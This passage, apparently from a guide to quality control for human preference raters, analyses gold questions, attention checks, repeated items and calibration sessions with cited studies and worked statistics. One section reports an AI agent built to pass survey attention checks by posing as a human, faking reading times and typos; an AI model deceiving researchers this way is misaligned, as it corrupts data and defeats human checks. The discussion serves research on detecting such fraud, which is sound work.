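Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at distinguishing good raters. This is the expected direction, but the evidence is thin. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent puts the standard error of the difference between the two gaps at about 5 points, more than the difference itself. A rater who guesses also has a one in four chance of getting two questions right. The researchers chose the seven scored pairs because a reward model assigned the existing label more than 90% confidence, so the experiment shows little about how well gold questions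 predict performance on hard comparisons.

It also does not show that gold questions made anyone work harder. Careful raters would probably have done better on both the gold questions and the other seven even without a bonus.

### When raters adjust their effort to the test

The pass rates above assume that each rater's effort is fixed. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about raters who know how the test works and choose their effort accordingly. The developer sets a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark τ. The rater then chooses an effort θ, which the developer can't observe. The developer estimates θ from the rater's answers to *n* gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches τ.

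If effort stays fixed above the pass mark, ordinary statistics is very encouraging. The chance that bad luck makes the rater fail shrinks exponentially:

$$P(\text{fail}) \approx e^{-nD}$$

Here *D* is positive and measures how far the rater's effort is above the pass mark. If the rater fails a test 1% of the time, they would fail a test twice as long about 0.01% of the time.

Once a long test makes passing almost certain, a strategic rater can work a little less hard and still almost certainly pass. The rater therefore benefits from reducing effort until it is just above the pass mark. A developer who wants effort to stay at a target level has to raise the pass mark as the test gets longer, until it is just below the target. As a result, even a rater who works exactly as hard as the developer wants is always close to the pass mark and sometimes fails.

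Liu and colleagues work this out first for a simple case in which each gold question yields a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. The rater stops cutting back when a little less effort would lose as much in expected bonus as it saves in work:

$$W\sqrt{n}\,\varphi(x) = E'(\theta), \qquad x=\sqrt{n}\,(\theta-\tau)$$

*W* is the value of the bonus, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, *E*′(θ) is the cost of slightly more effort, and *x* is the rater's margin above the pass mark in standard errors. As *n* grows, φ(*x*) has to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, which means that *x* grows only about as fast as √(log *n*). The chance of falling below the mark is roughly φ(*x*)/*x*, so

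$$P(\text{fail}) \approx \frac{E'(\theta)}{W\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

The theorem extends this to a wide class of tests, for which the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). When failures are rare, this variance is almost the same as the chance of failing. Liu and colleagues also show that in some cases no pass-or-fail rule can do better while keeping effort at the target.

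The table gives an invented example in which *W* and *E*′(θ) both equal 1. Both raters start with the same margin on a 20-question test.

| Gold questions | Chance of failing with fixed effort and pass mark | Chance of failing when the rater adjusts and the developer keeps effort on target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 400 | Under 0.0001% | 2.1% |

These failures cost the developer money. The model assumes that raters dislike risk, so they want extra pay for work that may go unrewarded through bad luck. The developer's loss, compared with what it would achieve if it could see effort directly, shrinks at the same slow rate as the failures. Halving the loss takes roughly three to four times as many gold questions.

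Paying in proportion to the average score works better in this respect. A rater who does slightly worse earns slightly less, so there is no threshold to stay just above, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu et al.) proves that no payment scheme can improve on this rate when effort varies continuously. However, proportional pay gives the developer less definite control over how much effort a rater chooses to make.

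The theorem assumes that raters can reduce their effort in tiny steps. If a rater can only read properly or click at random, a pass-or-fail bonus regains the exponential rate. Skimming is closer to what the theorem assumes. For the theorem to apply, raters also need to know roughly where the pass mark is and how well they are doing, and many probably don't. The theorem is best read as a warning against assuming that a longer test will keep a well-informed rater honest.

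### Does passing show that the ratings are good?

Developers use gold questions to infer how carefully raters handle real items. Raters who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to treat them differently, so those who answer the gold questions correctly are presumably taking care over the rest. This is a reasonable way to judge effort, but developers also need the ratings to be accurate.

Questions whose answers are certain tend to be easy. Liu and colleagues' two criteria conflict here, because the pairs on which a reward model is most confident are not a typical sample of the dataset, even if they look like one. Easy questions catch raters who guess but not raters who skim. A skimmer would pass a 20-question test of this kind almost every time. The gold set also needs enough long pairs to catch raters who give up on them.

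However, a question with a certain answer can still be hard. An algebra error in the eighth line of a proof is definitely an error, but many people will miss it. This is why PRM800K's control questions could test skill as well as attention. Developers can also write such questions about factual claims, code or arithmetic by having experts establish the answers first. This is much harder for tone or style, where a question that divides careful readers usually has no certain answer.

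Questions chosen with a reward model may also reflect the model's biases. If the model has learned from raters to favor confident writing, it will assign high confidence to the wrong answer on some pairs in which the worse response sounds better, and the developer will mark that answer as correct. If two of the marked answers in the 20-question test are wrong in this way, a careful rater who matches them only 10% of the time passes the test 92% of the time instead of 99%. With four wrong answers, that rater passes 62% of the time. Raters who share the model's bias still pass 99% of the time, so the test removes some of the people who could have corrected the error.

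Liu and colleagues recommend human review of the candidates, which is the obvious remedy, provided that the reviewers check facts and don't just confirm what looks right. The developer can also test whether the reward model's confidence tracks human agreement. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for a method of choosing among a model's responses. It used variation in reward-model scores as a substitute for disagreement between people, and checked this substitute against held-out human ratings. But such a check misses errors that the raters and the reward model share, so some of the reviewers need to know the subject.

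Raters can also defeat the test by working together. For *All That Glitters is Gold*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) built a browser plug-in and a shared server that let crowd workers pool information about the tasks they had seen and estimate which were gold. The attack exploited the limited size of the gold set and still worked when the questions were randomized or generated by a program.

Raters who compare notes can identify gold questions more easily when the set is small. In a hypothetical project, 500 raters each see 20 of 100 gold questions, and three raters judge each of 50,000 real comparisons. If ten raters compare notes, at least three of them will have seen about 32 of the gold questions but, on average, fewer than one of the real comparisons. Any item that three of them recognize is therefore almost certainly gold. The developer can use more gold questions, show each one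 less often and retire it sooner, but all of these take more expert time.

Workers who spot the gold questions do not necessarily do worse work. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini's longer version of the study, found that workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and overall quality rose. Workers who set up such a system themselves to save effort might behave differently. Still, the finding suggests that secrecy may matter less than developers assume. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, argues for making gold questions visible in tasks such as finding every face in an image, where some items take far more work than others.

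## Attention checks

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will pass. For example, a user asks how to repot a cactus, and the rater has to choose between advice on soil and a lasagne recipe. A gold-standard question can test whether a rater judges responses correctly, but an attention check tests only whether the rater reads them. Failing one is a fairly good sign of carelessness, but a rater who passes may still judge responses poorly.

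Attention checks also work where gold questions are hard to write. When a developer asks raters which of two poems they prefer, there is no correct answer, but the developer can replace one poem with a paragraph from a tax form to check whether raters are reading the text.

### Four common checks

An instructed item tells the rater which answer to give. For instance, the third paragraph of a long response might include the sentence "If you are reading this, choose response B." Such items catch raters who skip the text, but a rater who has seen one can scan for the next. In the Prolific experiment described earlier, instructed items did slightly worse than ordinary-looking gold questions, though the difference may be due to chance.

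A deliberately bad response is one the developer has spoiled so thoroughly that no reader should rate it highly. In *Play Favorites*, a study of whether AI judges favour their own writing, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) spoiled responses by pairing them with different prompts, deleting up to a third of their characters, or reversing the word order in each sentence.

A developer can also require raters to give a written reason for a choice. One rater in a Meta project praised a response for recognizing that "each child develops at their own pace", which would be hard to write without reading the response. A reason like "B is clearer and more detailed" is less useful as a check because it would fit almost any pair of responses. Writing a reason takes raters longer than clicking a choice, and someone has to review the reasons.

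A minimum reading time flags ratings that arrive too quickly. Most adults read about 250 words a minute, so two 300-word responses take a typical rater more than two minutes. To allow for fast readers, a developer might set the maximum speed at 600 words a minute and flag any rating of that pair made in under a minute. The minimum time should depend on the length of the text, since a fixed one-minute rule would be too strict for short responses and too lenient for long ones.

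### Meta's Community Alignment dataset

Meta used both attention tests and written reasons when it collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that raters were to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Meta therefore could not mark their choices as right or wrong.

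Each rater began with ten training tasks. A task was a conversation of several turns, and at each turn the rater chose among four responses. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a high school science project. One response was an essay, and the other three were about a Mediterranean cruise booking, a recipe and a joke.

Meta removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. It also grouped raters into queues of 500 people who shared a country and language. A queue could start the main collection only after its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests. Auditors then graded the written reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and at least 85% of a queue's reasons had to be of medium or high quality.

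During the main collection, raters had to give a reason for 28% of their annotations. Meta removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor reasons, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI to write their answers. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 raters for failing multiple quality or performance checks. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of them failed attention tests.

The attention tests may have accounted for few of these removals. If 9.4% of ten tasks were tests, the average rater saw about one, but removal required failing two. The rule could remove a rater only if the tests were unevenly distributed or some raters did extra training tasks.

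The 85% threshold for a queue was also fairly lenient. A rater who picks at random among four responses passes a test a quarter of the time. If a fifth of a queue guessed and everyone else passed every test, the queue would score exactly 85% and pass. The threshold is more useful for finding problems that affect a whole group, such as a bad translation or a confusing interface. The audits of written reasons were probably better at finding individual careless raters, because they continued throughout the project.

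Requiring written reasons as a check on carelessness also changed whose preferences Meta collected. Meta asked everyone to write them in English, including people rating Hindi or Portuguese responses, so that the vendor's managers could audit them all. The vendor also screened raters for some proficiency in English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may therefore not represent people in places where English is not spoken.

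### Attention and agreement

The Amazon study shows that a high score on attention checks is weak evidence about the rest of a rater's work. Three trained in-house raters scored each of 5,364 responses on six qualities. The team removed raters who repeatedly failed the attention checks and had others redo their work. Average accuracy on the checks was over 97% in the final data, partly because of these removals.

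Spiliopoulou and colleagues also had a more experienced team score 210 of the responses, and counted a rating as accurate if it fell between the lowest and highest of three expert scores. The table gives the results for three of the qualities and the average for all six.

| Quality | All three raters agree | Krippendorff's alpha | Within the experts' range | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
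| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 84% | 0.56 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 92% | 0.37 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.12 |
| Average of all six | 81% | 0.28 | 91% | 0.33 |

Most responses were good and got similar scores, which lowers alpha, as in the earlier example of harmful content. The low alphas therefore do not mean that the raters were careless. Spiliopoulou and colleagues report raw agreement for this reason.

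The high percentages are not strong evidence of skill either. On conciseness, someone who gave every response the top score would probably agree with the other raters most of the time and usually fall within the experts' range. The correlation of 0.12 suggests that the raters and the experts largely disagreed about which responses were more concise, although correlations also tend to be low when scores vary little. A sentence that runs backwards is much easier to notice than an answer that is slightly too long. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' raters found it easier to spot a mismatched response than a factual error.

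### Careful raters who fail

Careful raters sometimes fail attention checks because they misclick or lose concentration. Suppose a careful rater fails 3% of checks at random, and the project removes anyone who fails two. The project will have removed about 3% of such raters after 10 checks, 45% after 50 and 80% after 100. A rule that allows a fixed number of failures therefore ends up removing the people who do the most work.

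A rule based on the share of failures avoids this. If the project removes people who fail more than 10 of 50 checks, it will keep nearly all of these careful raters and almost nobody who guesses between two responses.

Other failures come from the design of the check. A rater who finds "choose response B" inside a model's output may reasonably treat it as a mistake by the model and mark the response down. If a user asks how to make a weapon, a rater who puts safety first might prefer an irrelevant joke to a response that gives instructions. A rater who can work out the meaning of a response with a third of its letters missing might still give it a high score for accuracy.

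Attentive raters can also fail a check because the interface hides the answer. Meta's instructions reminded raters to scroll all the way down and warned them that the page had two scrollbars. A rater who overlooked one of them could read everything on the screen and still miss the relevant response. As with gold questions, a developer should recheck any item that many otherwise good raters fail.

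### Careless raters who pass

Raters who skim can pass nearly every obvious attention check, just as they can pass very easy gold questions. Someone who reads only the first line of each response can tell a science essay from a recipe, but will miss a false claim in the essay's fourth paragraph.

A developer can make an attention check harder to pass by skimming if they put the fault later in the text. For example, a response about cacti could turn into a lasagne recipe in the last paragraph. This catches people who stop reading early, but some careful raters will also miss it, particularly if they have already found a good reason to prefer the other response. If the developer makes the fault subtler, by changing one fact about cacti, the item becomes a gold question and tests knowledge as well as reading.

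### Fast raters who may be competent

Reading times are harder to interpret than failed checks. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models and answered six questions about each pair. The slowest rater took a median of 418 seconds per pair, while the fastest took 108.

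The stories averaged about 530 words, so the fastest rater got through roughly 590 words a minute, even assuming that answering the questions took no time. A limit of 600 words a minute would have flagged nearly half of this person's ratings.

The researchers kept them all, explaining that the rater was an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady throughout. They also recalculated the results without each rater in turn. Leaving out the fast reader changed the overall rates at which raters preferred one type of model by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question. Leaving out some of the slower raters changed them by as much as 4.1 points.

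This is good evidence that the decision hardly affected the study's conclusions, but weak evidence that the fast reader was careful. On average, the seven raters preferred one type of model 55.2% of the time. Someone who clicked at random would choose it about 50% of the time, and leaving that person out would change the average by only (55.2 − 50) / 6, or about 0.9 points. The largest change came from leaving out a rater who chose that type 80% of the time. The test therefore detects unusual tastes much better than it detects guessing. A steady pace doesn't show that a rater was careful either, because a person can skim steadily.

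Comparing the fast reader with the others would not have helped much, since the raters hardly agreed (the average alpha was 0.07). A few attention checks would have been more informative. The researchers could have replaced the ending of one story with the ending of another and seen whether the fast reader noticed.

A rater can also have good reason to be fast, as when one response is plainly wrong from its first sentence. A developer can reasonably use reading times to decide whose work to inspect, but should have other evidence before discarding it. Slow times are weak evidence of careful reading, because a rater can leave the page open while doing something else.

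### AI agents that pass the checks

All of these methods assume that a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys on its own. It used a general prompt of about 500 words and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. The agent kept a consistent fictional identity, remembered its earlier answers, simulated realistic reading times and typed its answers one key at a time, with typos.

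Westwood tested the agent on 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also passed questions designed to catch false claims, some of which came from the enrolment process of CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants. For example, it never claimed to have visited the moon. Tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code, did not expose it because it declined 97.7% of them.

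These were survey questions rather than preference comparisons, but an agent that can pass them could probably also tell a science essay from a joke. Asking participants for written reasons is no longer a safe alternative. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), this was the best practice until language models could write convincing ones.

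Researchers disagree about how often agents get into real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can finish a survey when a person gives it the link. An agent would also need a credible account history to work undetected on a platform such as Prolific or CloudResearch. They say these platforms check devices, follow each participant's behaviour over time and look for unusual patterns across many participants. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

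Looking for patterns across participants is sensible. For example, none of Westwood's fictional respondents under 30 owned a home, which would look odd in a large sample even though each answer was plausible. But Rothschild and colleagues give no figures for how many agents the platforms catch. An account's history can also pass to a new user. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found people on Facebook buying and selling worker identification numbers for MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He also found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who answered surveys for money.

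Another analysis found that AI chatbots were not yet infiltrating online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Two of the analysis's authors work for Prolific and a third once advised the company, though an outside researcher called the work rigorous.

Platforms differ in how they verify that participants are human. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* notes that Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that most research platforms require little proof. Even a person who passes an identity check can let an agent do the work. Some researchers record whether participants copy or paste text, which can catch a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer but not an agent that types.

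## Repeated questions and unstable judgments

Unlike gold-standard questions and attention checks, a repeated question does not require the developer to know the answer in advance. If a rater prefers the first of two poems in the morning and the second in the afternoon, at least one of the ratings is a poor guide to that person's taste.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a method called self-consistency monitoring. The developer picks some comparisons at random from a rater's queue, shows each one again later, and counts how often the two answers match. Because raters are compared only with themselves, differences in taste between people don't affect the result.

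### Estimating attention from repeats

The method uses the coin-flip model, in which a rater pays attention to a comparison with probability θ and otherwise guesses. Guesses match half the time. An attentive rater may still waver on a close pair, so the model gives attentive answers a probability of 1 − δ/2 of matching, where δ is a wavering rate between 0 and 1. Overall,

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

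Replacing the probability with *m*, the observed share of matches, and solving for θ gives an estimate of the rater's attention:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{2m-1}{1-\delta}$$

For example, if a rater's answers match on 82 of 100 repeats and δ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.64 / 0.9, or about 0.71. The standard error is about 0.09, so the true value could easily be 0.55 or 0.85. To estimate it to within 5 percentage points, the developer would need about 1,100 repeats.

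The developer also has to find δ some other way, because the matches determine only the product θ(1 − δ). The same 82 matches imply an attention rate of 0.64 if attentive raters never waver (δ = 0) and 0.80 if δ is 0.2. The developer could, for example, give repeated questions to a few people it knows are careful.

In this model, a rater who attends to a comparison once attends to it every time it is shown. If attention instead varies independently between the two showings, θ² replaces θ in the formula, and a rater who attends 70% of the time would be estimated to attend only 49% of the time.

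A rater who always clicks the response on the left would match all their earlier answers if the layout stayed the same, so the developer should swap the two responses on some of the repeats.

### Repeats compared with expert inspection

Expert inspection becomes less informative as comparisons get closer to an even split. Liu and colleagues measure how one-sided a set of comparisons is with

$$\bar c = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

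Here *p* is the share of people who prefer the first response and *p*ₑ is the probability that the expert prefers it. The measure is 1 when everyone, including the expert, always makes the same choice, and 0 when people split evenly. With *n* checks, the smallest achievable error in estimating θ is proportional to 1/(c̄√*n*) for expert inspection and 1/((1 − δ)√*n*) for repeats. Repeats therefore allow a smaller error when 1 − δ is larger than c̄.

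The table shows roughly how many checks it takes to tell a rater who always pays attention from one who pays attention 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. It assumes the expert is as likely to prefer each response as the general population is.

| Method | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Repeats, attentive raters never waver (δ = 0) | 29 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 110 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.2 | 200 |
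| Expert, pairs that split people 99 to 1 | 65 |
| Expert, pairs that split people 95 to 5 | 190 |
| Expert, pairs that split people 73 to 27 | 5,800 |

Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case for expert inspection, in which the inspector knows exactly how the population would split on every pair. For three of their four datasets, the inspector still needed 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, experts would have to review a large part of the work. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the rating, but would then need a way to check them.

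The case for repeats is weaker than it appears from the table, because it depends on δ staying small even on close pairs. The researchers assumed values of δ for their comparison rather than measuring it in people who answered twice. Suppose careful raters have no settled view of a 73-to-27 pair and choose the first response with 73% probability each time they see it. They would then match their own earlier answer only as often as they match the expert, and repeats would have no advantage.

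### The argument that some ratings measure no preference

Self-consistency monitoring thus assumes that a careful rater has a preference that lasts from one showing to the next. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that this is often untrue. Their argument has five premises:

1. A rating can teach a model what people prefer only if the rater had a preference and the task captured it.
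2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion.
3. People also form opinions while answering, based on whatever comes to mind.
4. A genuine preference should produce much the same answer when the question comes back or its wording changes slightly.
5. Some ratings in public datasets change a great deal under these conditions.

They conclude that some ratings do not reflect a stable preference, and that collecting more of them cannot recover one. Developers should therefore check whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

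The second and third premises come from social science. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many survey respondents gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy question at different times. He called these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the answers shift sharply when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

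The psychologist Paul Slovic described opinions that people form while answering as constructed preferences. For example, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing. The political scientist John Zaller suggested that such shifts occur because people hold many considerations on an issue and answer from the few on their minds at the time.

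The fourth premise is a reasonable test, but a rater who fails it may still have a preference, because careful raters also change their answers when two options are close. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this with a category of genuine but unsettled preferences.

### Two datasets

For the fifth premise, they used two existing datasets. The first is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries held conversations with 21 language models and scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The second is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking).

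Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 did (36%).

Both figures overstate how unstable the raters were. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contain the same response twice. The other 71 contain different responses, almost always to the same prompt, and a rater may have good reason to score those differently. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the same study reports 43,933 similar PRISM pairs instead of 683, with large differences in 55% of them. The study does not explain why the counts differ, but many of the extra pairs may also be different responses to one prompt.

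The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. By their count, 106 of the 240 large differences were in the direction they expected, so in those cases the raters gave the answer the researchers considered right.

### Forty-four exact repeats

The strictest test covers 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by what could plausibly explain the difference.

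| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A response that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
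| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

A case was labeled a non-attitude when there was no apparent reason for a rater to score the same response highly one time and poorly the next. It was labeled a constructed preference when the rater could have been applying competing standards. One answer about Kanye West, for instance, could seem balanced or evasive. A case was labeled a measurement artifact when the rater seemed to have misunderstood the task or not read the response.

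The percentages cover only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so 57% is not the share of non-attitudes among all ratings, or even among ratings of greetings. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are in the full data.

Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. Kirk and colleagues showed raters two responses from the same model together after the first turn of each conversation, and a model can easily write the same short reply twice. In one case, a user thanks the model and the reply mentions tips on investing money. The rater gave this reply scores of 100 and 50, but is unlikely to have received it word for word in two separate conversations. Four of the published examples include a score of 50, the middle of the slider. If the slider started there, some raters may not have moved it for the second copy.

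### Changing the wording

No one rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset to test whether wording affects ratings. They judged three of the seven prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. For these three, 70.8% of rating pairs differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30.

In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Another rater gave 93 to a question about how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app, and 12 to a similar question from someone studying penetration testing.

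In the other four pairs, 7.9% of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. One rater gave a score of 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version in which they injure it over several days. The researchers interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, though they accept that this rater may have confused the two ends of the scale.

However, the prompts in each pair were worded differently, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The question about the security researcher includes the words "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" and could reasonably worry a reader more. Raters as a group scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, perhaps because maximizing power sounds like a more legitimate aim.

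The test also has no baseline for how much raters' scores would change if they saw exactly the same prompt again, so a developer can't tell how much of the difference comes from the wording. In a small follow-up survey that deliberately reworded questions, two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points.

A developer can check raters' consistency by repeating some items exactly and rewording others. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest exact repeats for about 5% of items and reworded versions for another 10 to 15%. For example, "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" but not "Is this response helpful and complete?", which adds a second criterion. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and preferably putting the repeat in a different session. For a job with 10,000 ratings at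 $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

They also consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to assess a rater, which seems optimistic. As with gold questions, that few can identify a rater who guesses throughout but not one who guesses occasionally.

### Consistent raters and high harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were more permissive. Raters above the median for inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points lower, on average, than those below it. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

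Both results come from comparing each rater's scores on different prompts, not from repeated questions. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied across random groups of prompts, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

The prompts within a theme differ in severity. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about privacy at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them at 95, 95, 95, 95 and 100. If both have a variance of 900 across random groups, their ratios of within-theme to random-group variance are 1.1 and less than 0.01. The second rater looks far more consistent and has an average score 46 points higher, but the first may be distinguishing carefully between mild and serious requests.

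Raters who always use the top of the scale for a theme will therefore be highly consistent and also give high harm scores. This could explain much of the 13-point difference. Filtering by this ratio might remove the raters who draw the finest distinctions.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. Verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when the panels contained only consistent raters, and for 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, the 17 flips are 11.3% and all 28 are 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two groups.

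Verdicts also flip more easily in this dataset than in most, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. When opinion is almost evenly divided, a small change in who sits on a panel can change the verdict.

### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistent raters were not simply inattentive. They note that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters scored clear cases sensibly. Inattention should affect clear cases as well as reworded ones.

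The third "equivalent" pair is good evidence against the idea that raters were guessing. Its prompts asked about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, and raters gave them an average harm score of about 6. If a rater gave one of these prompts a random score from 0 to 100, the two scores would differ by more than 30 points about 64% of the time. They differed by that much in only 5% of cases, which suggests that guessing affected about 8% of pairs. For the reactor and security pairs, the same rate of guessing would produce such differences in only about 3% of cases, but the actual figures were 24% and 22%.

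Skimming is harder to rule out, and attention checks rarely catch people who do it. A rater who skims can see that a question about a chief executive's degree is harmless, but may miss the part about disabling safety systems in a technical prompt.

For PRISM, the researchers classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They argue that inattention would not produce this pattern. But one of their main criteria for classifying cases was whether a preference was plausible for that kind of content, so the pattern follows largely from their definitions.

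Another objection is that developers can handle these problems with better statistical models of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that existing models mostly treat noise as random error that cancels out, whereas wording and task design have systematic effects. They see social science as a guide to the patterns that a better model should include.

The two positions are compatible. Ratings with no preference behind them do little harm if they split evenly, but when an irrelevant feature, such as an alarming technical term, tips most of them the same way, they become a shared error. A noise model can correct for this only if the developer has measured the effect, for example by rewording some of the questions. (Whether removing inconsistent ratings improves the trained model is a separate question, which the researchers leave open.)

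### A consistent rater who misreads the question

Suppose a developer asks raters which of two responses is more helpful, meaning more informative. The user has failed a driving test and asks how to prepare for the next one. One response offers sympathy and encouragement, and the other lists common faults and ways to practise. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" picks the first response, and picks it again when asked a week later.

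A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "encouraging" can score 100% on repeated questions. Changing "helpful" to "assists the user effectively" may not expose the misunderstanding either, since encouragement is a form of assistance. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things for different people. The rater's answers reflect a genuine and stable preference, but not the one the developer meant to measure.

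This rater and the others may all agree that a learner driver needs practical advice and disagree only about the meaning of a word, in which case the remedy would be clearer instructions. A developer who sees only the disagreement might conclude that this rater holds different values, and train a personalized model to suit them.

Statistical tests can help find such cases by identifying particular items on which groups of raters diverge despite giving similar scores overall. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. In the driving example, asking the rater why they chose the first response would probably reveal the problem within a minute.

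## Rater training and calibration sessions

A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "encouraging" can answer every repeated question consistently, so the developer may not notice the misunderstanding until it compares that rater's answers with other people's. In a calibration session, raters compare their answers early and discuss the differences.

### A session step by step

In this invented example, a project lead is training six raters to compare answers to household questions. Their instructions are to prefer the more useful answer.

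1. The lead picks 20 comparisons and writes down a reference answer and a reason for each. In one, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Response A gives four steps that work. Response B gives the same steps after three paragraphs about wool. The lead prefers A.
2. Each rater scores all 20 comparisons alone. If they talked first, the lead would get one group opinion instead of six separate ones.
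3. The lead looks for patterns. A rater who often differs from everyone else has probably misread the instructions. When all six contradict the reference, the reference may be wrong. On the rug, the raters split three against three, which suggests a gap in the instructions.
4. The group discusses the disagreements. Three raters explain that they chose B because it was more informative.
5. The lead revises the instructions, adding that extra material counts against an answer unless the user needs it for the task.
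6. The raters score 20 new comparisons, because everyone now remembers the answer about the rug.

If one rater matches the reference on 14 of 20 comparisons in the first set and 17 of 20 in the second, the improvement could easily be luck. The same improvement across all six raters, from 84 to 102 matches out of 120, is fairly good evidence that the group has learned something, as long as the second set is no easier.

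In statistics, "calibration" also means that a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A rater who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but would do badly in a calibration session, which compares ratings with reference answers. A rater who matches the reference 95% of the time but claims to be only 60% sure would do well in the session despite being poorly calibrated in the statistical sense.

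### OpenAI's summarization projects

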